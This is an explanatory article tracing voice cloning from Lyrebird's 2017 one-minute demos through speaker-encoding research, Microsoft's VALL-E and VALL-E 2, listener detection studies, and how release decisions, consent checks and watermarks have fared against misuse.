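# Voice cloning from short recordings, from Lyrebird's 2017 demos to Microsoft's VALL-E

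## What is voice cloning, and what did Lyrebird show in 2017?

Voice cloning means generating new speech in a particular person's voice from a recording of that person. A user supplies text and a voice sample, which is a short recording of the speaker, and the software produces audio in which the speaker seems to read the text aloud, even if none of its words occur in the sample. People who have lost their speech can use voice cloning to talk in something like their old voice. Podcast editors use it to correct a line without recording it again, and impostors use it to pose as other people.

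Voice cloning developed from text-to-speech (TTS), software that turns written text into spoken audio. For decades a TTS system came with one voice or a few, because each voice required hours of recording in a studio. In April 2017 Lyrebird, a startup in Montreal, announced that it could copy anyone's voice from one minute of audio. Less than six years later, *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) presented Microsoft's VALL-E, which needs three seconds.

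### Why a new voice once took hours of recording

For older commercial systems, engineers recorded an actor at length and stored the speech in small pieces. The software then found pieces that matched each new sentence and joined them. *A Survey on Neural Speech Synthesis* (2021) says this method produces clear speech with a timbre close to the original actor's, but requires a huge database covering every combination of sounds. Siri and Alexa still worked this way in 2017, according to Scientific American's *New AI Tech Can Mimic Any Voice*, so giving Alexa a man's voice meant recording a man from scratch.

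From the early 2000s, researchers also tried using statistical models to predict the pitch, duration and spectrum of speech. A signal-processing program called a vocoder then turned the predictions into sound. *Position* (2025), a paper on how to evaluate text-to-speech, recounts that the models tended to smooth away the natural variation in a voice and that the output sounded dull.

Neural systems kept the two steps and improved both. One network reads the text and predicts a mel spectrogram, a picture of sound energy by pitch and time. A second network, again a vocoder, turns the picture into a waveform. The intermediate picture is useful because raw audio is so bulky. At 16,000 samples a second, an average spoken word takes about 6,000 samples, according to *SampleRNN* (Mehri, Kumar and colleagues, 2016), a paper co-written by two future founders of Lyrebird. *Natural TTS Synthesis by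 Conditioning WaveNet on Mel Spectrogram Predictions* (Shen, Pang and colleagues, 2017) introduced Google's Tacotron 2, which uses this two-step design. Listeners rated its speech 4.53 out of 5, against 4.58 for professional recordings.

*Neural Voice Cloning with a Few Samples* (Arık, Chen and colleagues, 2018) reports that a network trained on a single speaker can need about 20 hours of audio, while one trained on 108 speakers together needed about 20 minutes from each. Most of those 20 hours go toward teaching the network things that have little to do with the speaker, such as how spelling maps onto sound and where a sentence pauses. Adobe demonstrated VoCo, a prototype audio editor, in November 2016 but never released it. VoCo also required 20 minutes of audio, while Lyrebird required one, according to The Next Web's *Eerie tech promises to copy anyone's voice* (2017).

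### Lyrebird's demonstration

According to Descript, the audio-software company that later took over Lyrebird, Alexandre de Brébisson, Kundan Kumar and Jose Sotelo started Lyrebird while they were doctoral students under Yoshua Bengio at MILA, the Montreal machine-learning laboratory. Their demonstration was a set of audio clips in which synthetic versions of Donald Trump, Barack Obama and Hillary Clinton discussed the startup. The company promised developers an interface that would do the same for any voice. Its website, as quoted in Private Internet Access' *Lyrebird.ai is a new site*, said the software used a minute of a person's audio to compute "a unique key defining her/his voice" and could then generate any sentence from that key. Researchers call such a key a speaker embedding, a list of numbers that summarises how a speaker sounds.

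De Brébisson told Scientific American that a minute of audio was enough because different voices have a lot in common, so a model already trained on several can learn another quickly. A minute captures much of what he called the voice's "DNA", though more audio would still help. This reasoning is sound, and later papers supported it, but it depends on how many voices the model was trained on. According to NVIDIA's *Recreate Any Voice Using One Minute of Sample Audio*, Lyrebird trained its network on just two speakers, a man and a woman, who each read ten hours of audiobooks. A model can learn very little about how voices differ in general from two people, so either that description was incomplete or the method relied on more than de Brébisson's explanation covered.

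Timo Baumann, a speech researcher at Carnegie Mellon University who was not involved with the company, could tell that the clips were synthetic. He heard a buzz and a faint robotic sheen, and he noticed that the clips lacked breaths and lip smacks, which carry meaning in conversation. He thought convincing real-time copies were still a few years away. The security technologist Bruce Schneier was already considering their risks. In *Forging Voice* (Schneier on Security, 2017), he rated doctored recordings a smaller danger than a phone call from an attacker who sounds like someone the victim knows.

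Lyrebird itself acknowledged the dangers on an ethics page, which, Biometric Update reported, listed misled diplomats, fraud and stolen identities, and warned that audio recordings were losing their value as evidence. The company proposed releasing the technology to everyone so that people would know voices could be copied. People did learn to distrust photographs after Photoshop, but knowing that forgeries exist helps most when there is time to examine a recording. Baumann thought experts would probably still detect tampering, but added, "I'm not saying that everybody will check." The Next Web raised the harder case of an employee who gets instructions by phone from someone who sounds just like the boss. Knowing that voices can be copied gives the employee a reason to be suspicious, but no way to verify the caller's identity during the call.

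In April 2017, outsiders had only Lyrebird's clips and its word as evidence for the claim about one minute of audio. Two of the three founders, Kumar and Sotelo, had co-written two relevant papers, but neither contains voice cloning from a short sample. *SampleRNN*, by Mehri and colleagues, describes a model that generates audio one sample at a time, with no text to steer it. They trained the speech version on 20.5 hours of a single voice actor and wrote that the result "at best sounds like mumbling". *Char2Wav*, by Sotelo, Mehri and colleagues (2017), added a network that reads letters or phonemes and produces acoustic features, which a SampleRNN vocoder turns into sound. This short workshop paper had samples in English and Spanish but, as it states, no comprehensive quantitative results. The third founder, de Brébisson, appears only in its acknowledgements. The group put its code online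 with a note that the version was "not ready for replication".

Better evidence came in January 2018, when a reporter tried the public beta for The Next Web's *I trained an AI to copy my voice* (2018). He read 30 sentences, about a minute of speech, then typed words he had not recorded and heard them in a voice he found eerily like his own. He doubted it would survive close scrutiny. One man's reaction to his own voice is a weak measurement, but it shows that a minute of speech was enough for the product to work at all.

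### Overdub and the consent check

The beta only accepted sentences read from the screen, so nobody could upload a politician's speech. That restriction remained after Lyrebird merged with Descript. On September 18, 2019, Descript (2019) announced the merger and launched Overdub, a cloning feature for its editing program. Descript users could already cut audio by deleting words from a transcript, and Overdub let them add audio by typing. *Descript Acquires Lyrebird and Lands $15 Million in Funding* (2019) reported that Lyrebird's website had begun redirecting to Descript's and that the old public demo had disappeared. The $15 million was investment in Descript, not the price of Lyrebird. By his own account on Y Combinator's *Lyrebird* page, Kumar went on to lead Descript's AI work for five years.

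To create a voice in Overdub, users had to record themselves reading randomly generated sentences. An impostor could not use existing recordings of someone's interviews, because they would not contain those sentences. Descript credited the Lyrebird team with the idea and described the restriction to one's own voice as "a deliberate limit rather than a technical one". The same software could have copied a stranger's voice from a podcast. The check therefore protects people only from Overdub's customers, and anyone with a comparable model can leave it out.

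Descript now requires a recorded statement of consent from the voice's owner, and it refuses to clone the voices of people who have died or who can't record the statement. Hugging Face's *Voice Cloning with Consent* describes a version of this check for developers. A language model writes two new sentences for each session, one of which states the speaker's consent and names the cloning model.

### Speaker adaptation and speaker encoding

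While Lyrebird was running its beta, larger companies began to publish methods along with measurements. Arık and colleagues, at the Chinese company Baidu, compared two ways of adding a new voice to a model that can already speak in many voices. Such a model is a function *f*(*t*; *W*, *e*), where *t* is the text, *W* is the network's weights, which all speakers share, and *e* is the embedding of one speaker. Training adjusts *W* and every speaker's *e* to make the generated audio as close as possible to the real recordings. A new speaker has no *e*, and the two methods find one differently.

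Speaker adaptation continues training on the new speaker's recordings and their transcripts, changing either *e* alone or both *e* and *W*. Speaker encoding leaves *W* unchanged and uses a separate network to compute *e* directly from the recordings, without transcripts.

Encoding was much faster than adaptation. It took 1.5 to 3.5 seconds per new voice and stored 512 numbers for it, whereas adapting the whole model took between half a minute and five minutes and left about 25 million parameters to store for each person. Adapting *e* alone was slowest, at around eight hours, because it needed many more rounds of training. With enough audio, though, adapting the whole model produced clones that sounded more like the person. On a four-point similarity scale, its score rose from 2.59 with one clip to 3.16 with ten, while encoding without further tuning rose from 2.48 to 2.85. Two real clips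 of one person scored 3.91 on the same scale, and clips of two different people scored 1.52. None of the cloned speech sounded very natural (3.16 out of 5 at best), partly because the underlying model was itself poor.

A few months later, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Transfer Learning from Speaker Verification to Multispeaker Text-To-Speech Synthesis*, combined encoding with Google's much better speech models. They first trained an encoder on a separate task, deciding whether two recordings came from the same person. This training moves embeddings of the same speaker's recordings close together and those of different speakers apart. The training data could be noisy and needed no transcripts, so the team could use 36 million utterances from 18,000 people. Tacotron 2 then took the text and the speaker's embedding, a list of 256 numbers, and predicted a mel spectrogram, which a WaveNet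 vocoder turned into sound. The system could copy a speaker who was not in the training data without any further training, which researchers call zero-shot cloning.

Training the encoder on more voices made the clones sound more like the people they copied. Listeners rated the similarity of new voices at 2.23 out of 5 when the encoder was trained on 1,200 people, and at 3.03 when it was trained on 18,000. These figures support de Brébisson's argument and add the number of voices involved, which is far more than two.

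Jia and colleagues also tested how well the method worked on speakers outside the training data. For speakers it had been trained on, from a collection of clean British-accented recordings, the similarity rating was 4.22. For other speakers from the same collection, it fell to 3.28. Those clones matched the speaker's gender and pitch but often missed the accent and characteristic rhythm. When the same model was given speakers from a set of American audiobooks, the rating dropped to 1.82. Two different real people of the same gender from the audiobooks scored 1.83, so for unfamiliar kinds of voice, a clone resembled its target about as much as another person of the same gender would have.

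By the end of 2021 the gap had narrowed. Casanova, Weber and colleagues (2021), in *YourTTS*, also fed speaker embeddings into the model. For new speakers from the same British-accented collection, they scored 4.17, compared with 4.19 for real recordings. Unfamiliar voices were still hard to copy. The model had learned Portuguese from a single male speaker, and its zero-shot copy of a Portuguese woman scored only 2.77. Briefly retraining it on data that included 20 seconds of her speech raised the score to 4.43 but made the result sound slightly less natural. They tried this on just four people, and advised using more than 45 seconds of speech for good quality. They also published the code and the trained models.

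### Twenty minutes, one minute, three seconds

| System | Year | Length of voice sample | Evidence at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adobe VoCo | 2016 | 20 minutes | Stage demonstration |
| Lyrebird | 2017 | 1 minute | Audio clips, then a public beta |
| Google's speaker encoder | 2018 | About 5 seconds | Published listening tests |
| YourTTS | 2021 | One sentence, or 20 to 61 seconds with retraining | Published listening tests, public code |
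| VALL-E | 2023 | 3 seconds | Published listening tests |

Sample length is a bad measure of progress in voice cloning, even though it fell about four-hundredfold between VoCo and VALL-E. In 2018, Jia and colleagues varied the length of the sample and got similarity scores of 2.85 from one second of speech, 3.17 from two, 3.31 from three and 3.28 from five. Ten seconds did no better, which they attributed to the embedding being too small to hold whatever else a longer recording might have revealed. A system's three-second sample length can therefore partly reflect its inability to use more speech.

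Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the 2018 systems could produce high-quality speech from three seconds of audio when the speaker resembled those in the training data. VALL-E's three-second figure was therefore five years old when the system appeared, and any advance must lie in how closely it copies a voice and how wide a range of speakers it can copy. The required sample length also did not keep shrinking. OpenAI's Voice Engine, first developed in late 2022, uses a 15-second sample, according to the announcement quoted in FlowingData's *OpenAI previews voice synthesis*.

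## How does VALL-E copy a voice from three seconds, and how good is the copy?

VALL-E generates speech much as a text model generates writing, by predicting what comes next from the start of a sequence. Its sequences consist of codes that stand for short slices of sound, and Wang and colleagues call it a neural codec language model. Unlike earlier cloning systems, it does not reduce the voice sample to a speaker embedding or predict a mel spectrogram.

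### Turning sound into codes

A neural audio codec is a neural network that compresses audio into a small set of discrete codes and rebuilds the sound from them. Engineers developed such codecs to send audio over networks using less data. VALL-E uses an existing one, EnCodec, which converts each second of audio from 24,000 samples into 75 frames of eight codes each.

The first code is the position of the closest match in a table of 1,024 entries. That match is rough, so EnCodec subtracts it from the original and finds the closest match for the remainder in a second table of the same size. It repeats this with whatever is left over, through an eighth table. The first code contributes most to the rebuilt sound, and the later ones add progressively finer detail.

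Each code is one of 1,024 values, so it takes 10 bits. A three-second voice sample becomes 225 frames of eight codes each, for a total of 1,800 codes, or 18,000 bits. The same three seconds of ordinary 16-bit audio take up 1,152,000 bits, 64 times as many. A language model can handle the shorter sequence, and the codes still preserve the speaker's voice, even if the codec's training data did not include that person.

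### Predicting the codes

VALL-E first converts the text into phonemes, the basic speech sounds of a language. It places the phonemes from the sample's transcript before those of the new sentence, so it needs a transcript as well as the recording. Two networks then generate the codes.

The first network predicts the first code of each frame, one frame at a time. At each step it computes a probability for each of the 1,024 values, based on the phonemes, the first codes of the sample and the first codes generated so far. VALL-E then draws a value at random according to those probabilities, so the same text comes out differently each time. The sequence ends when the draw produces an end marker, so the length of the sentence doesn't have to be fixed in advance, which would be hard because people speak at different speeds.

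Once the length is known, the second network can process all the frames in parallel. It predicts the second code of every frame in one pass, the third code in the next, and so on for seven passes, always taking the most probable value. Unlike the first network, it receives all eight codes of each frame in the sample.

Let **x** be the phonemes, **S** the sample's codes and **C** the codes of the new sentence, with **c**₁ the sequence of first codes, **c**₂ the sequence of second codes, and so on. The probability that VALL-E assigns to the whole sentence is then

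*p*(**C** | **x**, **S**) = *p*(**c**₁ | **x**, **S**₁) × *p*(**c**₂ | **c**₁, **x**, **S**) × … × *p*(**c**₈ | **c**₁, …, **c**₇, **x**, **S**)

The first network computes the first factor, using only the sample's first codes, **S**₁. The second network computes the other seven, each of which depends on the layers of codes already generated.

A four-second sentence has 300 frames. The first network takes 300 steps to produce the first code for each frame, and the second adds the other 2,100 codes in seven passes. Predicting all 2,400 codes one at a time would take about eight times as many steps.

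### Why VALL-E needs no retraining

Wang and colleagues trained the first network on 10 to 20 second stretches of audiobook to predict only one thing, the next code, from the phonemes and the codes before it. A narrator's voice normally stays the same over such a stretch, so the network had to continue the voice in the earlier codes to predict well. When a user supplies three seconds of a new speaker, the codes from that recording take the place of the opening of a training clip, and the network continues them without any change to its weights. Text models can similarly pick up a new task from a few examples in the prompt, an ability known as in-context learning.

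The codes describe the whole sound, including the room. Given a sample with an echo, VALL-E produces a sentence with an echo, while YourTTS, the 2021 system used as the baseline, produces clean speech. Anger in the sample also carries over, although VALL-E was not trained on recordings labelled by emotion. Wang and colleagues attribute the echo to the variety of recording conditions in the training data. They presented audio examples of both effects but did not measure how reliably either occurs.

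### Training and test results

VALL-E was trained on 60,000 hours of English audiobooks read by about 7,000 people. Earlier systems had used 600 hours at most. The recordings had no transcripts, so the team used a speech recogniser to produce transcripts and accepted its mistakes. Training ran on 16 Nvidia V100 GPUs, a small cluster even in 2023.

The main test used LibriSpeech, another audiobook collection, with speakers who were not in the training data. A speaker-recognition model compared each clone with the sample and gave it a speaker similarity score from -1 to 1. Word error rate (WER) is the percentage of words that a speech recogniser got wrong when it transcribed the audio. For SMOS, listeners rated similarity to the speaker from 1 to 5.

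| | Speaker similarity score | WER | SMOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| YourTTS | 0.337 | 7.7% | 3.45 |
| VALL-E | 0.580 | 5.9% | 4.38 |
| Real speech | 0.754 | 2.2% | 4.5 |

VALL-E's main advance was in similarity to the speaker's voice. When listeners compared the naturalness of pairs of clips on a scale from -3 to 3 (CMOS), VALL-E beat YourTTS by only 0.12. Its similarity rating from listeners (SMOS) was close to that of real speech, but that result comes from only 40 sentences and six raters, and the automatic similarity score shows a much wider gap.

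Part of that gap comes from the codec. In *VALL-E 2*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) used the codec to compress and rebuild real recordings, without any cloning, and the similarity score fell from 0.779 to 0.715. Even a model that predicted the codes perfectly would therefore lose some similarity to the original voice.

In another experiment, Wang and colleagues withheld the sample from VALL-E's first network but still gave it to the second. Speaker similarity fell from 0.585 to 0.236, while the word error rate did not change. The first code of each frame evidently determines much of whose voice the speech resembles, and the later codes cannot correct it if it is wrong.

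Results were weaker on VCTK, a collection of speakers with many different accents. VALL-E's SMOS there was 3.81, compared with 4.29 for real speech and 3.70 for YourTTS, which had the advantage of training on most of those speakers. Wang and colleagues blame VALL-E's training data, which contained few strong accents and consisted mostly of people reading aloud.

Unlike Google's 2018 system, VALL-E benefited from longer samples, since it can use every frame of the sample. On VCTK, similarity rose from 0.382 with three seconds to 0.484 with ten. Some of that rise comes from the measurement, because real recordings also scored higher with longer samples, at 0.546 with three seconds and 0.620 with ten.

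VALL-E also slurred, skipped or repeated words. This can happen because nothing in the first network forces it to go through the phonemes in order and use each one once.

### VALL-E 2 and "human parity"

VALL-E 2, the 2024 successor, made two changes. The first was to how the system randomly draws each code. Drawing from all 1,024 values occasionally picks a bad one, while drawing only from the most probable values can make the network repeat itself endlessly, for example by producing nothing but silence. VALL-E 2 draws from the most probable values, then checks the drawn value against the last ten codes. If it already makes up more than a tenth of them, the system draws again from all 1,024. On LibriSpeech, this method, called repetition aware sampling, cut the word error rate from 3.1% for a retrained VALL-E to 1.5%, about the same as for real speech (1.6%).

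The other change was to predict the first codes of several frames in one step. Grouping frames in twos reduces a four-second sentence from 300 steps to 150, with little loss of quality. Groups of eight were too coarse, and the word error rate rose to 4.2%.

Chen and colleagues said VALL-E 2 was the first zero-shot system to achieve "human parity", which they defined as scoring at least as well as real recordings on accuracy, naturalness and similarity. On LibriSpeech, its SMOS was 4.61 (±0.19), against 4.13 (±0.32) for real speech. But the test used only 40 sentences, and the error ranges overlap. The original VALL-E also outscored real speech in this test, with 4.45, although it had scored below real speech a year earlier.

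A clone can sound more like the speaker in the sample than a second genuine recording does. This is probably because the clone copies the sound of that particular sample, while another recording of the speaker can differ in tone or pace. Real speech still scored higher on the automatic similarity measure, 0.779 to 0.643.

On VCTK, listeners rated VALL-E 2 about the same as real speech when they compared it with a three-second sample. With a ten-second sample, real speech scored 4.74 and the two tested versions of VALL-E 2 scored 3.95 and 4.26. The paper's conclusion covers only these two datasets, both recordings of people reading sentences aloud. The evidence supports a claim of parity for short, read sentences judged against a few seconds of audio, but not for conversation.

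### Can listeners tell a clone from a real voice?

Larger studies of commercial systems have since had listeners judge whether two clips come from the same person and whether a clip is a real human voice.

Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025, *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*) cloned the voices of 220 people with ElevenLabs' instant cloning service and played the clips to 604 listeners, about half of whom answered each question. Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025, *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*) also used ElevenLabs, making 40 clones from about four minutes of speech each, and asked 50 listeners per experiment whether each voice was human. The largest study, *VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026), collected 124,876 judgments from 1,290 listeners on the voices of 100 American public figures, with clones from another company, Cartesia.

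| Study | Question | "Yes" for clones | "Yes" for real speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrington and colleagues | Same person? | 83% (median) | 100% (median) |
| Tang and Groh | Same person? | 59% | 69% |
| Barrington and colleagues | Human? | 39% | 67% |
| Lavan and colleagues, clones and real voices | Human? | 58% | 62% |
| Lavan and colleagues, with invented AI voices added | Human? | 70% | 72% |

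The two studies of identity differ mainly in their real recordings. Barrington's speakers recorded themselves answering prompts in one web application, so two clips of the same person sounded very alike. Tang and Groh used separate interviews and podcasts, and listeners often thought two real recordings of one person came from different people. Compared with this more realistic baseline, listeners matched clones to the real speaker ten percentage points less often. They answered "same" for 26% of pairs of different real speakers, so they were not giving that answer to everything.

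The two studies probably differ on how well listeners can tell clones from human voices because they edited their recordings differently. Lavan and colleagues removed breaths and background noise from both the clones and the real recordings, and regenerated clones with obvious flaws. Listeners could then barely tell the two apart. Somebody preparing a fake message could do the same clean-up, but it also made the real voices less lifelike. Barrington and colleagues' clips kept more of the irregularities of natural speech, and listeners did better, especially with longer and unscripted clips. In a follow-up with 30 people, median accuracy was 57% for scripted clips and 77% for unscripted ones. Barrington and colleagues suggest asking a suspicious caller open-ended questions, although their data could not fully separate the effect of spontaneity from that of length.

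Listeners also did somewhat better than chance in other studies. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) reviews earlier experiments, many of which report accuracy between 60% and 80%. Knowing the speaker doesn't guarantee success. In one of those experiments, participants correctly recognised a clone of a familiar professor's voice only 37% of the time. Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026) also found performance above chance in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*. Brief practice may not help much. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, it changed listeners' brain responses to synthetic voices but not their accuracy. People in most of these experiments knew that some voices were fake and were listening for them, which gave them an advantage over someone answering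 an ordinary phone call.

Tang and Groh also tested how well automatic similarity scores predict what people hear. The best of eleven models accounted for 61% of the variation that any model could have explained. At high scores, listeners accepted clones less often than they would have accepted real recordings with the same score, so high scores overstate how convincing clones are. The study did not include the model that scored VALL-E, but its results suggest that a score near that of real speech does not prove a copy would convince people.

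### A current system

*Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that follows the same basic plan as VALL-E but is trained on much more data, over five million hours of speech in ten languages. It can also clone a voice from three seconds of audio. Its faster codec uses 12.5 frames a second with 16 codes each, so a four-second sentence takes 50 sequential steps in the main network instead of VALL-E's 300. The larger model can deliver its first piece of audio in about a tenth of a second, fast enough for live conversation.

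That model's word error rate was 1.24% on the English part of Seed-TTS, a widely used test set. VALL-E's 5.9% came from different sentences and a different recogniser, so comparing the two figures does not give an exact measure of progress. In a separate multilingual test, the newer model's similarity scores ranged from 0.714 in French to 0.817 in Italian and Portuguese, with 0.775 in English. ElevenLabs' Multilingual v2 scored only 0.613 in English. Lavan and colleagues' listeners could barely distinguish that model's clones from human speech, so a voice can sound human without being an especially close copy.

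Some newer systems drop discrete codes to avoid the information loss they cause. *dots.tts Technical Report* (2026) describes one that predicts continuous values and reports an English similarity score of 0.771 on Seed-TTS, while *FireRedTTS3* (2026) reports 0.717 for Qwen3-TTS on the same benchmark. Predicting continuous values can let small errors build up, however, because there is no table of valid codes to correct them. *Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS* (2026) also reports that trying too hard to reduce word error rates made speech less natural and expressive.

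An independent test of Qwen3-TTS went beyond clean, read speech. In *Beyond the Benchmark*, Baroudi, Labrak and colleagues (2026) played three listeners a real clip from a recorded meeting and a clone speaking the same words, and asked which was real. The listeners chose the clone in 27.0% of rounds when the system used the sample with its transcript, and in 35.6% when it used only a speaker embedding. Guessing would give 50%. For three older systems, they chose the clone in at most 9% of rounds. The panel was tiny, and comparing two clips side by side is a much stricter test than hearing a single voice on the phone. The listeners said the clones lacked the sounds of the room and kept too steady a pace.

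By automatic measures, Qwen3-TTS does much worse on acted emotional speech than on audiobooks, and worse still on air-traffic-control radio. It also still sometimes repeats, skips or invents words, particularly when the sample is short and its transcript contains a mistake. With one wrong word in a three-word transcript, 65% of clips had suspected errors of this kind, compared with under 20% when the transcript was longer than eight words.

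## Did keeping VALL-E unreleased keep the capability out of reach?

Microsoft's decision not to release VALL-E kept voice cloning out of others' reach only briefly. ElevenLabs opened a voice-cloning service to the public less than three weeks after the January 2023 paper, and by mid-August anyone could download an unofficial version of Microsoft's model for free.

### What Microsoft said

In a short paragraph on broader impacts at the end of their paper, Wang and colleagues warned that people could use VALL-E to fool voice-identification systems or impersonate someone. They added that it would be possible to build a detector for VALL-E's output, and promised to apply Microsoft's AI principles as they developed the models further. They did not say they were withholding the model because of these risks.

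AI Business' *Microsoft's VALL-E Generates Speech From Just 3 Seconds of Audio* noted the absence of code and suggested that the risk of misuse could be the reason. TechRadar's *Microsoft has a new text-to-speech AI tool to wow and annoy us* drew a similar inference. The guess is plausible, but companies also keep code private for commercial reasons.

Microsoft said on the project's website that real-world use with new speakers should include a procedure to ensure that the speaker approves and a model that detects the synthetic speech. In 2024, it called VALL-E 2 purely a research project and said it had "no plans" to put it in a product or expand public access. That statement, on Microsoft's *VALL-E Family* page of audio samples, lists the risks of misuse but doesn't explicitly give them as the reason, although The Decoder reported it under the heading "No release due to high risk of misuse".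 Microsoft's notice was still online in July 2026.

### Rebuilding VALL-E from the paper

The VALL-E paper gave outsiders most of what they needed to rebuild the model. It described both networks in detail, the codec and the audiobook recordings were already public, and Microsoft had trained the model on only 16 GPUs. YourTTS, which could already do zero-shot cloning, had been free to download since before VALL-E existed, so Microsoft could withhold only VALL-E's improvement over it.

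A programmer known as lifeiteng wrote an open version of VALL-E's training code. On August 14, 2023, Plachtaa (2023) released *VALL-E X*, a trained model based on Microsoft's multilingual extension of VALL-E. It generated speech in English, Chinese and Japanese, copied a voice from three to ten seconds of audio, and ran on a graphics card with 6 GB of memory. People without such a card could try it in a web browser. The MIT licence allowed anyone to use, change and redistribute it. Plachtaa's team said one reason they built their own model was that Microsoft had not released any code or models.

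It is harder to establish how close the copy came to the original. Plachtaa published audio examples but no speaker similarity scores. Bozik, Verberne and Borekens (2024), in *VALL-E Revisited*, also offered only samples, but they described the work involved. Standard accuracy figures did not reliably show whether their model was learning, so they devised their own measure. The network that adds the finer codes became unstable in training until they adjusted its size and settings. A mask determines which parts of a sequence the network can use, and the speech was unintelligible unless they applied the same mask when generating speech as in training. Such mistakes are hard to diagnose without the original code.

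Bozik and colleagues got speech they considered high quality from 221 hours of recordings, less than half a percent of what VALL-E used. Copying VALL-E evidently took expertise, but not a large company's resources. They also pointed out that secrecy kept other researchers from properly checking Microsoft's results.

### VibeVoice, released and partly withdrawn

Microsoft did release a voice-cloning model, VibeVoice-TTS, on August 25, 2025, according to the log in its *VibeVoice* (2025). The model can generate up to 90 minutes of conversation between as many as four speakers, and it can copy their voices from recordings. Microsoft removed the code on September 5, saying it had found people using the tool "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent", but gave no details.

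By then other people had copies. According to Hugging Face's *vibevoice-models*, someone had re-uploaded the largest model, of about seven billion parameters, the day before. Another uploader argued in Hugging Face's *VibeVoice 7B* that the MIT licence permitted redistribution, and invited any rights holder who disagreed to file a takedown request. Volunteers preserved the code in GitHub's *VibeVoice* and added tools for training the model further. By June 2026 there was also a Mac version, Hugging Face's *VibeVoice CoreAI*.

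Microsoft's own withdrawal was partial. In July 2026 Microsoft's *VibeVoice* collection still included the smaller 1.5B model, though not the large one, and Microsoft's *VibeVoice-1.5B* was still online in August. Another account still offered the large model in Hugging Face's *VibeVoice-7B-hf*, with a short program for cloning a voice. Microsoft was more careful with a faster model it released in December 2025. It supplied the voice prompts itself, partly to reduce the risk of deepfakes, according to a copy of its instructions in ivanrdg's *VibeVoice*.

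The safeguards listed for VibeVoice-TTS were a spoken disclaimer, a watermark and logging of requests. None checked whether the speaker had agreed to the use of their voice, although Microsoft had said that real-world use of VALL-E should include such a check. The terms of use prohibited impersonation without recorded consent, but relied on users to comply.

### What other companies did

ElevenLabs, a startup founded in 2022, opened its service before adding restrictions. It announced its public beta on January 23, 2023 (Harrison Dupré, *Startup Shocked When 4Chan Immediately Abuses Its Voice-Cloning AI*). Users could upload a few minutes of anyone's speech and type whatever they wanted the voice to say. Fortune (2023) reported that the results soon included a fake Emma Watson reading from *Mein Kampf*. Requiring a few minutes of audio instead of VALL-E's three seconds hardly protects celebrities,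 whose recordings are widely available, but it offers more protection to a private person whose only recording is a voicemail greeting.

A week after the launch, ElevenLabs acknowledged a growing number of misuse cases. Engadget's *A new AI voice tool is already being abused* listed the remedies the company was considering, from asking for ID to approving each clone by hand. It chose milder ones. Tech Newsday's *ElevenLabs announces safeguards to curb usage of voices for abuse* (2023) reported that ElevenLabs would stop free users from creating custom voices, ban abusive accounts and launch a detector. By November 2026, according to ElevenLabs' *Safety*, the company also blocked clones of celebrities and other high-risk voices, and required verification for its Professional Voice Cloning tool. It admits that its safeguards sometimes miss malicious users.

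OpenAI was more cautious. It had used Voice Engine since September 2023 to give ChatGPT a few voices based on professional actors, according to its *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024). In March 2024, OpenAI revealed in *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024) that the model could copy other people too, but only a small group of partners could use it for that. They had to get each speaker's explicit consent and tell listeners that the voice was artificial. OpenAI also urged banks in the announcement to stop accepting a customer's voice as proof of identity.

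Access widened slowly. In *Updates for developers building with voice*, Salama (2025) announced that more of OpenAI's customers could use its Custom Voices feature, subject to approval. In October 2026, OpenAI still required approval to clone a voice from a recording, as well as a second recording of the same speaker reading a fixed sentence of consent. By then, competitors also offered cloning. Google's *Voice replication* describes the feature in its Gemini service for developers, and xAI lets users create up to 30 custom voices for free.

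People who want to avoid a company's rules can use a model with open weights, which anyone can download and run, such as Qwen3-TTS, which needs three seconds of audio. Botmonster Tech's *Voicebox clones your voice and gives it to Claude Code* (2026) describes a free app that runs any of seven speech engines on the user's own computer. Some developers of open models attach conditions. The licence for Supertonic 3, a speech model released in 2026, forbids impersonation without consent and requires users to disclose that the speech is artificial, according to UnityCoder's *VOXFORGE*. Such terms give the developer grounds for complaint but do not stop the program from running.

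### How well do consent checks work?

In March 2025 the American nonprofit Consumer Reports published a test of six commercial voice-cloning products. The testers tried to clone an employee's voice from existing audio, according to IT Brew (2025). Four products (ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo) only required them to tick a box or make a similar declaration that they had the right to use the voice. Resemble AI required a live recording, but the testers got around this by playing the audio from a computer, NBC Miami reported. Descript required a recorded consent statement, which was difficult to fake without a clone from another service.

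Consumer Reports concluded in *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* that four of the six companies failed to take basic steps against unauthorised cloning. It called for a technical check of the speaker's consent. Its test shows how easily a stranger could get a clone from each service, but not how often this happened.

Speechify has since tightened its consent check. In July 2026, the Consumer Federation of America accused it of enabling impersonation scams in *Speechify's Unfair and Deceptive Practices*. By September, Speechify had told developers in *Migrating to verified voice-cloning consent* that a customer's own declaration was no longer enough and that they now had to prove the speaker's agreement. It turned off the old method on September 23. The timing doesn't prove that the complaint caused the change, but the change shows that a stricter check was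 commercially possible.

### What still works once the weights are public

A consent check like Overdub's applies only to customers of the company that runs it, so it doesn't restrain people who have their own copy of a model. Open models also weaken the checks at commercial services, because an impostor can use an open model to generate the consent statement a company asks for.

A watermark is a signal hidden in the audio that software can later find. It can show that a clip came from a particular system, but its absence doesn't show whether a clip is real or synthetic, since real recordings and clips from other systems also lack it. If a separate program adds the watermark after the speech is generated, a user can delete that step. A watermark that the model has learned to produce is harder to remove, although further training might weaken it. The *vibevoice-models* page describes VibeVoice's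 disclaimer, watermark and logging as built into the weights. Logging can't be, because a file of weights cannot send out a record of how someone uses it on a private computer.

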